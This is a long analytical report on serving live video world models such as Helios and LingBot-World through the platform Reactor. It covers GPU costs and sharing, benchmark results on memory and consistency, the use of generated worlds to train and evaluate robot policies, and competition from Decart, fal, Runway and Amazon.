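Autoscaling accounted for most of the reduction in cost. Removing it raised the cost by 42.9% on average, compared with 15.0% for removing migration. But releasing a GPU saves money only if the operator can stop paying for it or use it for something else. Shengshu returns released GPUs to an internal pool, where they are used for other work. Reactor rents its GPUs on undisclosed terms, and if it has committed to paying for a fixed number for a year, releasing one at night saves nothing.

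Better scheduling probably can't reduce the cost much further. TurboServe's arrangement of sessions was within 3.6% of the best possible one on average, and its autoscaling cost was within about 6% of the cost under a scheduler that knew future demand. (One of the three results behind the second figure shows TurboServe costing less than that scheduler, almost certainly because two numbers in a table are swapped.) Further savings would have to come from faster models or cheaper hardware.

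Jiang and colleagues don't say how long a chunk plays, so it is unclear how smoothly the video ran. In the tests where they report generation time, an average chunk took 0.9 to 1.2 seconds to generate. That is fast enough if a chunk plays for 1.4 seconds, but too slow if it plays for 0.75. The team has published its code, so another operator could check.

### Why Helios would be hard to share

*GENSERVE* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that batching hardly helps with ordinary video generation. A GPU has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them, and batching saves time when the fetching is slower than the calculating. The paper estimated that a five-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, generating 81 frames at a time, performed about 1,200 calculations for every byte it fetched, even at a low resolution. One video was enough to keep the GPU fully occupied,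 so generating two together took about twice as long. This means that a in the formula for batching is close to zero.

This is consistent with the results for TurboServe. Its models generate short chunks, and most live models of that kind are small, which leaves a GPU with more spare capacity. But Helios looks more like the model that Ye and colleagues tested. It has 14 billion parameters and processes about 11,000 tokens at full resolution, whereas 1,344 tokens were enough to fill the GPU in their low-resolution case. Similarly, vLLM reports that batching requests for MiniMax H3, the model from which FastH3 derives, did not reduce the delay.

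If two viewers shared Helios on one H100, each would get fewer than ten frames per second. A chunk would take 3.4 seconds to generate instead of 1.7, and a new prompt would take effect after 3.4 to 6.8 seconds, plus network time. Sharing would halve the hardware cost per viewer, but the video would no longer run in real time.

A faster GPU would have room for a second viewer, but it wouldn't necessarily save money. At the November prices, a B200 costs 3.2 times as much to rent as an H100, but it ran Krea's model only about 1.6 times as fast. If Helios sped up by the same factor, each frame would cost about twice as much on a B200, though the delay would be shorter. Amazon Web Services offers purpose-built chips as another way to lower the cost.

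LingBot-World 2.0 also has a memory problem. Its parameters take up 28 gigabytes and each session's stored history takes up about 23, so two sessions would nearly fill an H100 before any computation. Moving a session would also take longer than in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Sending 23 gigabytes over the 50-gigabyte-per-second links between their servers would take almost half a second, which would cause a visible pause unless the player had some video buffered.

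For large models, suspending idle sessions is the more promising way to share, though it would save more in a design tool than in a game. Shengshu's users write a prompt, look at the result and refine it, often leaving the model idle. Someone watching a live world may not touch the keyboard for a minute but still expects the scene to keep moving, so the operator can't suspend that session without freezing the picture.

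Reactor's documentation describes a GPU as "dedicated to your session" and doesn't mention sharing. Reactor also connects each user to a GPU in the same region to limit network delay. That divides the GPUs into smaller groups, which need proportionally more spare GPUs.

If users come and go independently, a group that serves N sessions on average needs roughly N + 2√N GPUs to have enough about 98% of the time. A single group serving 100 sessions therefore needs 120 GPUs, while four regional groups serving 25 each need 35 apiece, or 140 in total. Each model also needs its own GPUs, because loading another set of parameters takes time, so each added model divides the supply further.

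Reactor could offer a cheaper shared service for small models and for tools whose users often pause. But in a game that runs on Helios, a single player uses the full capacity of an H100.

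## Are generated worlds consistent enough for entertainment and robotics?

Generated worlds are consistent enough for planning a film scene or running a stream that an audience steers, but most stop preserving a place within a minute after the user leaves it. In robotics, they can help developers rank control programs before trying them on real robots. They are less reliable for predicting how often a program will succeed or how it will fail.

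### Turning away and turning back

The simplest test of a generated world's consistency is to look at a building, turn until it is out of view, and turn back. A video world model has no stored copy of the building, so it has to generate it again, and the new version can match the old one only if the model still has some information about it.

Comparing the picture before and after is a poor way to score this test. If the user asks for a 90° turn and the model turns 80°, the view on return is of a slightly different place, and a comparison of frames would count the difference as forgetting. *WorldRoamBench* compares shapes instead. The researchers send a model along a path and back again. Their software finds the moment when the model actually turned round, then builds a cloud of 3D points from the video on each side of it. The main part of the memory score is

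retention = min(1, σ/δ)

where δ is the average distance from a point in the first cloud to the nearest point in the second. Even two clouds of the same unchanged scene would differ a little, so the team estimates this noise, σ, by splitting the first cloud at random and measuring the distance between the halves. If the clouds are twice as far apart as the noise alone would explain, retention is 0.5. A second score swaps the two clouds, which penalises the model for things that appear only on return. The memory score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model has to do well on both.

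A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean the model preserved half the scene. The method also measures only shape, so a model could still score well if a wall changed colour.

For the action score, software estimates the camera's movement from the video and works out which keys would have caused it. Strict accuracy requires an exact match with the keys the user pressed, while partial accuracy gives credit if at least one key matches. A third measure compares the shape of the camera's path with the ideal path. The first-person score is the average of all three. Third-person scoring leaves out strict accuracy because a camera circling a character turns and moves at the same time.

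The visual score is

(A + (1 − D_A) + I + (1 − D_I))/4

where A rates how attractive the frames are, I rates their sharpness and freedom from noise, and each D is the relative drop from the best three seconds of the video to the worst. Comparing the best with the worst catches a picture that collapses halfway through and then recovers. A physics score covers solid objects, gravity, reflections, shadows and rigid structures. Each of the four scores counts for a quarter of the total.

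### Good control and poor memory

The team tested 12 models on 1,006 cases lasting 10 to 60 seconds. Ten were open models, and the other two were Genie 3 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster, whose parameters are not public. The table gives first-person scores out of 100 for five of the models. Lyra 2.0 is an open model from NVIDIA.

| Model | Action | Visual | Physics | Memory | Memory, up to 15 seconds | Memory, over 30 seconds |
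|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 76.3 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 72.1 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 90.8 | 69.6 | 51.5 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 53.9 |
| Happy Oyster | 88.2 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 58.0 | 67.1 | 41.3 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 90.7 | 68.6 | 43.5 | 52.8 | 71.8 | 35.2 |
| LingBot-World | 90.8 | 69.3 | 31.1 | 43.9 | 57.8 | 26.3 |

LingBot-World ranked third of the 12 models for action but tenth for memory. Its exact rank for action means little, because the top four models are within a point of each other. For memory, it is 28 points behind Genie 3.

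Memory also declined much more than control as runs got longer. Across all 12 models, the average memory score fell from 65.4 in the shortest runs to 41.3 in the longest, while the average action score fell only from 82.6 to 79.6. LingBot-World 2.0 followed keyboard commands as well in long runs as in short ones, but its memory score halved. A likely reason is that its cache holds only about 4.5 seconds of video at 16 frames per second.

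Genie 3 had the best memory, but its movements matched the pressed keys exactly only 62% of the time. These results may be connected, because a model that turns less than the user asks keeps more of the scene in view and has less to remember. The team designed its scoring to reduce this effect but doesn't claim to have removed it.

The third-person test, in which the camera follows a character, covered only five models. LingBot-World 2.0 came first for visual quality and fourth for memory. Even that memory score overstates its performance, because the team scored memory only in runs where its software could track the character. LingBot-World 2.0 passed this check in 54% of runs, compared with 84% for Genie 3 and 96% for Happy Oyster.

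The team multiplies the third-person total by this pass rate, which puts Happy Oyster first with 70.7, ahead of Genie 3 with 61.9. Without the multiplication, Genie 3 would lead 73.8 to 73.3. The adjustment is reasonable, since a game is unplayable if the character vanishes. But researchers at Alibaba's mapping division led the benchmark, and the adjustment moves Happy Oyster, an Alibaba product, into first place.

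The largest gap was in mechanics, the part of the physics score that covers collisions, falls and passing through solid objects. In first person, Genie 3 scored 61.5 and Happy Oyster 45.5, while every open model scored below 8 and four scored zero. Genie 3 was less likely to pass through walls when the view included a held object, such as a cup or a weapon. The researchers suspect that the model relies partly on visual patterns from its training footage, without fully representing what makes a wall solid.

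These scores don't cover Genie 4, which Google released later, and they may not hold for the versions of LingBot-World and Happy Oyster that Reactor hosts.

### Pictures without a record of the world

An ordinary simulator keeps a list of the objects in a scene, with their positions and properties, and other programs can read it. Wang and colleagues examined 163 papers that built world models and found only six that offered a way to look up the state of objects or their physical parameters while the model was running.

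A survey of 200 works compared world models with eight capabilities of traditional simulators. Of those works, 62.5% made a main contribution to controllability and only 17% to physics. These percentages show what researchers worked on, not how well they did, but they fit the benchmark results. Wang and colleagues attribute both vanishing objects and impossible collisions to models learning what usually comes next in video and sampling from that. A physics engine instead calculates the next state from fixed laws.

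The missing record makes evaluation harder too. A tester can query a simulator to find out whether a cup is on the table, but with generated video, a person or another program has to inspect the images. Ahres said that nobody, including DeepMind, had solved the evaluation of interactive worlds. In his view, picture fidelity is fairly easy to assess, but judging a whole world over time still depends heavily on people watching it. He said that Reactor's research team was working on the problem but did not describe how.

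Benchmarks such as *WorldRoamBench* have made progress, but they rely on other AI models as judges. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores for robot videos with people's ratings of whether the video showed the right outcome. A general-purpose vision-language model, which answers questions about images, rated the physical interactions, and its ratings had a slightly negative correlation with the human ones (−0.11). A score for keeping the background steady did worse (−0.45), because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background.

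The team then trained a vision-language model for this job, and it gave the same rating as people for 88% of more than 5,000 videos. Automatic judges can therefore work for a narrow task with clear outcomes, but it would be harder to train one for an open-ended world where users can do whatever they like.

### Film and advertising

Previsualisation needs the least consistency. A director trying out camera positions or lighting needs a shot to stay consistent for several seconds, and mistakes in the background don't matter because the crew will build the real scene later. SANA-Streaming, which Ahres suggested for this work, takes the layout and the actors' movements from existing footage, so it has less to generate from scratch or carry over from earlier frames.

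A scene with several shots is harder to keep consistent because the same people and places have to reappear. With LongLive-2.0, repeating a person's description in each shot's prompt doesn't guarantee the same face.

Finished footage also needs more detail than most live models generate. A 4K frame has about 21 times as many pixels as the 832 × 480 frames that LingBot-World produced in the benchmark, and about nine times as many as Genie 3's frames. Software can enlarge a frame, but it has to estimate the missing detail, and errors are more noticeable in faces and lettering than in clouds.

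Visko, a start-up whose Orbis model is in Reactor's catalogue, says it has overcome both the resolution limit and drift. *After raising $10M in funding, Visko debuts Orbis, its first live model* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Orbis streams 4K video at 24 frames per second. Visko's chief executive, Qing Yin, says the model can run for hours without observable loss of colour or quality. Visko attributes this to an internal state that evolves continuously, so the model doesn't have to rebuild the world for each new prompt. These are the company's own claims, and picture quality is only part of consistency, which also requires a street to be the same street when the viewer returns to it.

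Advertisers need exact control. Ahres says that brands care about a single wrongly coloured pixel in a logo. A video model generates the logo again in every frame, so its letters and colours can change slightly. For a logo in the corner of the screen, the application can place the real image over the generated video. For a logo on a can in someone's hand, it would also need the position of the can and of any fingers in front of it, and few models supply that information.

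Characters that belong to a studio or brand raise a similar problem. *WorldRoamBench* used a vision-language model to rate how well a character kept its identity, body and appearance. Converted back to the judge's ten-point scale, the average scores were 8.3 for Happy Oyster, 7.6 for LingBot-World 2.0 and 6.6 for LingBot-World, in runs of up to a minute. A score of eight might be fine for an anonymous hiker in an advert, but the owner of a famous cartoon character would probably reject it. Ahres expects live generation to eventually replace adverts made in advance, if brands become comfortable with it.

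### Games and audience-directed streams

A livestream that viewers steer by voting is easier to keep consistent than a game, because the story keeps moving and viewers can't turn the camera to check what was behind them. Even Helios, with its few seconds of memory, can be good enough. The application can store the plot as text and repeat the important facts in each prompt. This would let a red-haired captain reappear after ten minutes, though perhaps with a different face.

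A player who explores a world can discover its mistakes. If a quest requires the player to leave a key in a room and return for it, both the room and the key must still be there. LingBot-World 2.0 is unlikely to preserve both reliably after 30 seconds. Happy Oyster is a better choice for a third-person game on Reactor because it rarely loses the character, but it also forgets much of the scene in long runs.

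Games also have rules. A developer can keep the score, the player's health and the list of locked doors in ordinary code. But the code also has to detect when the player has reached a locked door, and the world model sends back only video. A second model could identify events in the video, but it would add delay and make occasional mistakes. If the player walks through the locked door, the code can end the game or change the prompt, but it can't make the door solid.

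Reactor leaves such checks to developers. Ahres says that some have released theirs as open source and that Reactor reuses community work. For now, the technology suits games that work around its weaknesses by using short scenes, dreams in which places are supposed to change, or journeys that never double back.

Training simulations need to be more accurate than games because a student may learn from a wrong outcome that looks convincing. Ahres describes a project in which aspiring doctors add or remove a medicine and see what happens to a patient. A video model can show the patient recovering whether or not the drug would work, so the medical knowledge has to come from another source.

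### Generating experience for robots to learn from

A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Training one takes a lot of experience, which is expensive to collect. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) explains that every attempt uses hardware time, objects need resetting and machines need maintenance. Internet video isn't an adequate substitute because it doesn't systematically cover the physical properties, robot designs and failures that a policy has to learn about.

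Ordinary simulators can supply more experience, but developers have to build the objects and arrange the scenes. Taiuti told Shao that world models could save some of this work by generating environments from prompts. Ahres reports that there is substantial activity among robotics labs and that the models could give them practically unlimited examples.

More examples help only if they show what would really happen. *WorldRoamBench* doesn't test this, because its users move around without picking anything up. *MiraBench* (2026) reports prompting Wan 2.2 for a video of a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated one of the robot lifting it. The paper attributes the mistake to training footage in which robots mostly succeed. A policy trained on many such videos might learn to grip carelessly.

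Recordings of robot failures are scarce, so *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes substitutes by altering the movements recorded in successful attempts, for example by shifting the gripper or closing it at the wrong time. Because no real video showed the results of these altered movements, the team had the model generate several outcomes for each one. They scored the outcomes for physical plausibility and for how well they followed the movement, then trained the model towards the better ones.

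Errors are more dangerous when a policy practises inside the generated world by trial and error. With a fixed set of training videos, people can at least look for bad examples and remove them before training begins. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that a policy practising in a generated world is optimising against the model's predictions and may learn to exploit their flaws. If an object jumps into the gripper whenever the arm moves in a certain way, the policy will be rewarded for moving that way. *HaWMPO* (2026) presents a training method that penalises badly hallucinated stretches of video so that they have less influence on the policy.

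### Testing a robot's control program

Testing a robot policy in a generated world is a more modest use than training one there, and researchers have compared the test results with those from real robots. The test starts from a photograph of a real scene. The policy takes in the image and outputs a movement, and the world model generates what the robot's cameras would record next. They alternate until the task ends, and a person or a program then judges whether the robot succeeded. This could save a lot of labour. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenVLA, a robot policy, in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes each.

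An early study by Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that tests in a generated world preserved the ranking of robot policies. The model copied the movements of robot arms well but did poorly at showing realistic contact with objects.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison at Google DeepMind. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to robot footage and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the generated tests accurately ranked eight versions of a policy. The team then changed the background, added toys as distractions or introduced unfamiliar objects. The model correctly predicted that new objects would cause the most trouble and distractions the least.

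Several teams reported closer agreement in 2026. *PlayWorld* trained its model on a robot's unsupervised play, and *SC3-Eval* adapted a model that predicts both the results of actions and the actions that led to a result. *Physical Canvas* combined vision with touch, and *ProWorld* added examples of failure to its training data. The table gives the correlation between generated and real success rates, where 1 means they rise together in a straight line.

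| Study | What the team compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | One policy under different conditions | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Policies with widely varying success rates | 0.88 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies, average of four tasks | 0.89 |
| *SC3-Eval* | Seven policies | 0.93 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |

The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the teams used different robots, tasks and policies. Models can differ widely within a single set of tests. On the same 12 combinations, *ProWorld* reports a correlation of 0.67 for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for the older Ctrl-World. *Physical Canvas* averaged only 0.60 before its team added information about the state of the scene to the training.

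A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the policies are very different, but developers often need to choose between two versions that are almost equally good. Real trials are noisy as well. *PlayWorld* ran 20 per policy, so the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time would typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

Some teams therefore also report how serious the ranking mistakes are. For n policies, the mean maximum rank violation is

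MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

where R is a policy's real success rate, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the generated test puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. *SC3-Eval* reports 0.119. For each policy, its worst ranking mistake involved another policy whose real success rate differed by about 12 percentage points on average. A developer could use such a test to discard weak policies but would still want real trials to choose between the best ones.

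### What correlations miss

A generated test can rank policies well and still get their success rates wrong. *ProWorld* fits its results with the line

generated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5

in percentage points. A policy that never succeeds on the real robot would appear to succeed 10.5% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 84%. Without the examples of failure, the useless policy would have scored 18%.

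*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, whereas Choromanski and colleagues' model made them harder. Because the bias differs between models, no general correction can fix it, and each model needs its own comparison with real trials. Even that comparison may not hold for a new policy. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

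Developers also need to know why a policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found only weak agreement with reality at individual stages of a task, even where success rates agreed. A generated robot might drop a cup that the real robot would have failed to pick up. Both attempts count as failures, but a developer watching the video would try to fix the wrong movement. *SC3-Eval* reports that its model reproduces the failures of individual attempts, so the weakness may not apply to every design.

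Most of the tests are short. Choromanski and colleagues used eight-second episodes, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling another. The *SC3-Eval* team tested episodes of about 20 seconds and expects drift in much longer ones. Ma and colleagues measured the decline over 40 seconds, using a standard score for how far generated video departs from real video. For a small version of Wan 2.1, the score rose from 197 in the first eight seconds to 321 in the last eight. When they gave the model a compressed history and a permanent first frame, much like those in Helios, the scores were far lower but still rose steadily, from 35 to 98.

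These models may be better suited to finding dangerous behaviour than to estimating success rates. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into pictures of a robot's workspace. When they told the generated robot to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand. When they told it to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The real robot behaved the same way when the team recreated the scenes with props. Developers can check each suspected danger this way, so an occasional false alarm does little harm. However, a policy that behaves safely in the generated world may still be dangerous outside it.

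Reactor's current catalogue is not well suited to such tests. Its navigable worlds respond to keys and camera movements, while a test of a robot arm needs a model that responds to the arm's movements. Ma and colleagues found that supplying these movements as a map aligned with the picture more than doubled a measure of how accurately the generated arm followed its path, from 0.16 to 0.35. Taiuti plausibly argues that the same engine can run both kinds of model, but a robotics company would probably have to bring its own model or wait for Reactor to add one.

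### Controlling a robot live

Taiuti also sees advantages in running models for robots in the cloud. Developers get more computing power without adding hardware to each robot, and they can upgrade the computers without replacing parts across a whole fleet.

To control a robot live, a video world model would have to predict the results of several possible movements before the robot chose one. The model in *SC3-Eval* takes 2.3 seconds to generate one chunk of video on a GB200, one of Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips. That is acceptable for a test that can pause, but far too slow for a robot catching a falling cup.

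Another kind of world model outputs movements directly. Wang and colleagues treat these models separately from those that generate video, and the movement models are closer to what a working robot needs. The policy that Choromanski and colleagues tested plans one second of movement at a time, at 50 positions per second, and can run on a single GPU with little delay. With a plan of that length, a robot could keep moving through a short network delay, so cloud control might work for slow tasks. The robot would still need a way to stop safely on its own if the connection failed. Shao describes Reactor's service as a way to test robot software and gives no example of the service controlling a working robot.

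### Who uses Reactor

Overworld is the clearest named user. Reactor said in May that the lab was using the platform to support development of its interactive world models. This is real use by a company that understands the technology, but it is a launch partner's development work rather than a finished product with paying customers.

Visko supplies the Orbis model to Reactor's catalogue and also offers it on its own website. The listing shows that a model developer found Reactor worth using as a sales channel, but it doesn't show how many people use Orbis there.

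The other users are unnamed, as are the studios and robotics companies whose demand Reactor cited in May. By October, the company had told Shao that Hollywood studios, advertising platforms and streaming services had "active projects" on the platform. That is stronger evidence than demand, since a company can want a service without trying it. But a project could be anything from a short experiment by one employee to a programme in production, and Reactor hasn't said which. Ahres has also described users building interactive livestreams, cooking simulations and editing tools, again without naming them.

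Reactor increasingly emphasizes robots, but the list of active projects includes no robotics companies. The company cites unnamed projects in media, while its public evidence for robotics is still limited to stated demand and plans to buy robots for testing.

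## Can a separate serving company keep its place?

Reactor can probably remain one of several companies that host live video models, but it is less likely to become the main one. Lightspeed hopes it will become "the de facto inference platform for real-time video models". For that to happen, four premises have to hold:

- Good models come from many makers, who let other companies host them.
- Serving the models live is too hard for most makers and application developers.
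- Cloud companies and chip makers don't take over the business themselves.
- Many customers will pay for live generated video.

Neither Lightspeed nor Reactor has set the argument out in this form, but their case needs all four.

### Was there really no platform before Reactor?

When it launched on 28 May 2026, Reactor (2026) said that "no platform exists to run these models in production" or to let developers build on them at global scale. At least two companies were already selling something close to such a platform.

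One was Decart, an Israeli company that makes live video models. By December 2025, it had published a software kit that transforms a user's camera video as it arrives. By April, Decart's *Getting started* described the platform as "designed for production use". In May, Decart charged two cents a second, or $72 an hour, for live editing at 720p with its Lucy 2.1 model. Like Reactor, it sent the video over WebRTC and gave browsers short-lived tokens instead of the secret key.

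The other was Odyssey, which trains world models. In late January, Odyssey announced in *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here* that any developer could use its Odyssey-2 Pro model through an API, or programming interface. eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment* reported that the model produces 720p video at 22 frames per second for minutes at a time. Odyssey also let many people watch a single interactive stream, which makes an audience-directed show cheap.

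Decart and Odyssey each served their own models, though, while Reactor hosted models from several makers. So does fal, an older company that sells access to many kinds of generative model. In July, fal offered Decart's newest live editing model for four cents a second in its listing *Lucy 2.5*. Decart had released the model that same month, so the listing doesn't show whether fal hosted live video when Reactor launched.

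| Company | Whose models it served | What developers could build with | Available by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decart | Its own | Live editing of camera video | December 2025 |
| Odyssey | Its own | Interactive streams | Late January 2026 |
| Reactor | Several makers' | Interactive streams, later also worlds and live editing | March 2026 |
| fal | Several makers' | Live editing with Decart's Lucy 2.5 | July 2026 |

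Reactor's claim was therefore wrong as worded, unless "global scale", which Reactor did not define, means something that Decart and Odyssey didn't offer. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Reactor was early in offering live models from several makers through one interface.

Being early may not keep customers for long. TanStack supports Reactor and fal in the same library, and a developer can switch the server code between them by changing a few lines. The developer also has to rewrite the browser code, which is different for each company, but that is a small job compared with building the rest of a product.

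Reactor's and fal's catalogues also overlap. Reactor offers FastH3, a faster version of the model MiniMax H3, and fal offers a live service called H3 Max Director. Developers who have spent months learning which prompts work with a model have a reason to stay with that model, but not necessarily with the company that hosts it.

### Will model makers let Reactor host their work?

Reactor can host an open-weight model without a separate agreement only if the licence allows commercial use. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone run a model, change it and sell access to it without paying the maker, if they keep the required notices. Alibaba released Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 under this licence, and the teams that turned them into Helios and the first LingBot-World used it too.

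LTX-2, which Reactor offers for talking avatars, has a more restrictive licence. Its maker, Lightricks, requires companies with annual revenue of $10 million or more to buy a commercial licence. Most film studios earn far more than that, so a large customer should check whether its host's agreement with Lightricks covers it.

The permissive licence that lets Reactor serve Helios also lets Amazon, fal or a customer host it on the same terms. This limits what Reactor can charge, because customers can compare its price with the cost of renting a GPU. Reactor's example price for Helios is about twice the price of renting an H100, and Decart's price for Lucy 2.1 was almost 12 times Reactor's price for Helios. The two products differ in resolution and purpose, but Decart could also charge for a model that nobody else was free to copy.

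Reactor's agreements with partners are more valuable. Reactor sells access to Happy Oyster, whose parameters Alibaba hasn't published. But there is no public evidence that Reactor has exclusive rights to any model, and Visko also sells Orbis directly.

Some of the strongest makers serve their own models. Google sells access to Genie 4 through its Gemini API. On 3 September, Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) presented a live world model that generates 720p video at 24 frames per second, with sound. Runway built the model by further training its own video and audio generator to generate piece by piece.

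Runway also designed its own way of controlling the model, called WorldPrompt. One part describes what stays the same, such as the place, the characters and the laws of gravity. The other lists events with start and end times, each addressed to a character or to the scene. One user can move a character while another changes the weather. A host could pass these commands on, but developers would still have to do most of the work of learning them, even with Reactor's uniform way of opening sessions.

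A maker can also stop publishing its models. When Alibaba launched Wan 2.5 in September 2025, it offered the model through its own services and did not release the parameters. This matters to Reactor because Helios and LingBot-World are earlier versions of Wan retrained for live use, which was possible only because Alibaba had published those versions.

The best answer to this worry is that makers often sell their models directly and also let other companies serve them. According to Shao, Runway unveiled an open-weight version of its world model within weeks of introducing GWM Worlds 2. Decart sold Lucy directly and also let fal sell it. Companies with little money for marketing have an even stronger reason to let others sell their models, and those that sell chips or cloud services may publish models to attract users.

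Reactor is unlikely to run out of models, but it may not get the best ones as soon as their makers' own customers do. It may also get less capable versions, as it did with LingBot-World 2.0.

### Is live serving too hard for others?

Free software already does part of a serving company's job. vLLM reduced the time to make a ten-second clip with MiniMax H3 from 82.2 seconds to 56.9, using the same eight B300 GPUs and the same number of denoising steps. The team combined small GPU operations, split the decoding among all eight GPUs and moved less data between programs. FastH3, a retrained version of the model, needed about 8.7 seconds, mainly because it runs the network four times instead of 49. The tests used different prompts and software versions, so the times aren't exactly comparable, but retraining clearly saved more time than better serving software.

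vLLM calls a clip real-time if the whole file is ready in less time than it takes to play. It says this "does not mean streaming delivery or time to first frame". A live service also needs software to manage each session.

Reka, a company that trains models for robots and media, built much of this for itself. Reka's *Real-Time Video Generation* describes a live version of its 30-billion-parameter video model, which is more than twice the size of Helios. The original had to run its network over 100 times to generate each segment. Reka distilled it with FastGen, a free Nvidia toolkit. The distilled model was 11.8 times faster, and human judges in a blind test found no major loss of quality.

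Reka then extended vLLM's software for video. It added a layer that treats generation as a continuous stream and accepts new instructions while the stream is running. It also reduced the delays between processes and stored the model's numbers at lower precision so everything fits on one server. The system generates 720p video at 24 frames per second on H100s.

Reka's experience is good evidence that a capable laboratory doesn't need Reactor. It is weaker evidence about live worlds, because each Reka segment continues from only the last frame of the previous one. The server only has to keep one picture between segments, while LingBot-World 2.0 has about 23 gigabytes of stored history. Reka's service is also in closed beta, and the company hasn't published its response delay or how many users it can serve at once.

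Most application developers are in a much weaker position than Reka, which had its own H100 cluster and help from Nvidia's engineers. Even some model makers, such as Overworld and Visko, have chosen to use Reactor. According to Nexithon Technologies, Reactor's investor Sapphire names Overworld as the first paying production customer and lists Visko as running on the platform.

A host can also pool customers whose busy periods differ, an economic advantage that free software can't remove. Suppose ten developers each average four live sessions. Under the N + 2√N rule for independent users, each developer needs eight GPUs, or 80 in total. A host serving all ten averages 40 sessions and needs about 53 GPUs, a third fewer, if the developers use the same model in the same region.

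Pooling is probably the strongest reason for a separate serving layer. But the largest host benefits most from it, and a cloud company can also use its idle GPUs for many other kinds of work, so the advantage would go to Amazon rather than Reactor.

### Amazon's other role

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Reactor's preferred cloud provider. It also designs chips called Trainium as an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, and sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS could therefore earn money from Reactor's growth or compete for Reactor's customers.

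On 23 November, Amazon announced that it had agreed to buy the technology behind the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS) and hire Decart's three founders and their technical team. Amazon did not give a price, but a person who spoke to Bloomberg put it at about $7.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*). The deal still needs regulatory clearance.

DOS makes a model run faster on a particular chip. It tunes the kernels and includes special compilers that translate the model into instructions for the chip (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*). Decart also uses kernel fusion, which combines several operations into one program so that the chip doesn't have to repeatedly store and fetch intermediate results. Decart claims that DOS can make some networks a hundred times cheaper to run, but it has published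 few details.

Decart's work on Trainium is closer to Reactor's business. GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) reports that Decart cut the time to process a frame of live video from 40 milliseconds to 10. A 30-frame-per-second camera sends a new frame every 33 milliseconds, so the faster version finishes each frame before the next arrives. Processing time is only one part of the response delay.

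Amazon (2025) claimed that Decart generated live video four times faster on Trainium3 than on GPUs, at half the cost. Neither company named the GPU in the comparison, and "half the cost" is ambiguous. If it means half the cost per frame, Reactor could halve its hardware bill if it got the same result. At the example price for Helios, it would then cover the hardware by selling 24% of its GPU hours rather than 48%. If it means half the hourly price at four times the speed, each frame would cost an eighth as much. Either way, Helios might not gain as much as Decart's models did.

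Reactor already uses Trainium. About ten days before the company announced Nvidia's investment, its chief technology officer, Bryce Schmidtchen, discussed efficiency on Amazon's science blog, including "how you schedule the inference on the given chip, in our case Trainium". He was explaining that scheduling matters and naming a chip that Reactor uses. Nexithon Technologies read too much into the quotation when it took Trainium to be the deciding chip. The remark doesn't show how much of Reactor's video runs on Trainium, and Nexithon itself reports that Reactor also serves video on Nvidia GPUs.

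Amazon's purchase could help Reactor by making Trainium cheaper for live video. If Amazon gives the software to every customer, competing hosts would benefit too, and Reactor's own kernel work, which Lightspeed praised, would be less of an advantage.

The deal does not make Amazon a live video host, at least for now. Deutscher reports that it excludes Decart's models, including Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3, and GeekRadar finds no reason for AWS customers to expect access to them. Peddie (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium*, notes that Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside its own data centres, where buyers will need easy-to-use software. Amazon therefore seems to be interested mainly in selling chips, and a successful Reactor would help it do that. The deal may even weaken a competitor of Reactor's, because Decart keeps its models but loses the people who built them.

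Still, Decart's history is a reason to doubt that Reactor will stay independent. In December 2025, CTech's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future* described Decart as one of Amazon's largest AI customers. By May 2026, Amazon and Nvidia were both investors, according to *Decart's $300m Funding Round Strengthens AWS Integration with Trainium Chips* on the investment site Rallies. Six months later, Amazon agreed to buy Decart's core technology.

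Deutscher reports that in September Anthropic walked away from a $6 billion deal to buy Decart. In August, Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia had left talks to buy the company and that SpaceX and Nebius were interested. If these unconfirmed reports are right, Reactor's preferred cloud provider, its other cloud provider and one of its investors all considered buying a competitor to Reactor.

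### Nvidia's interests

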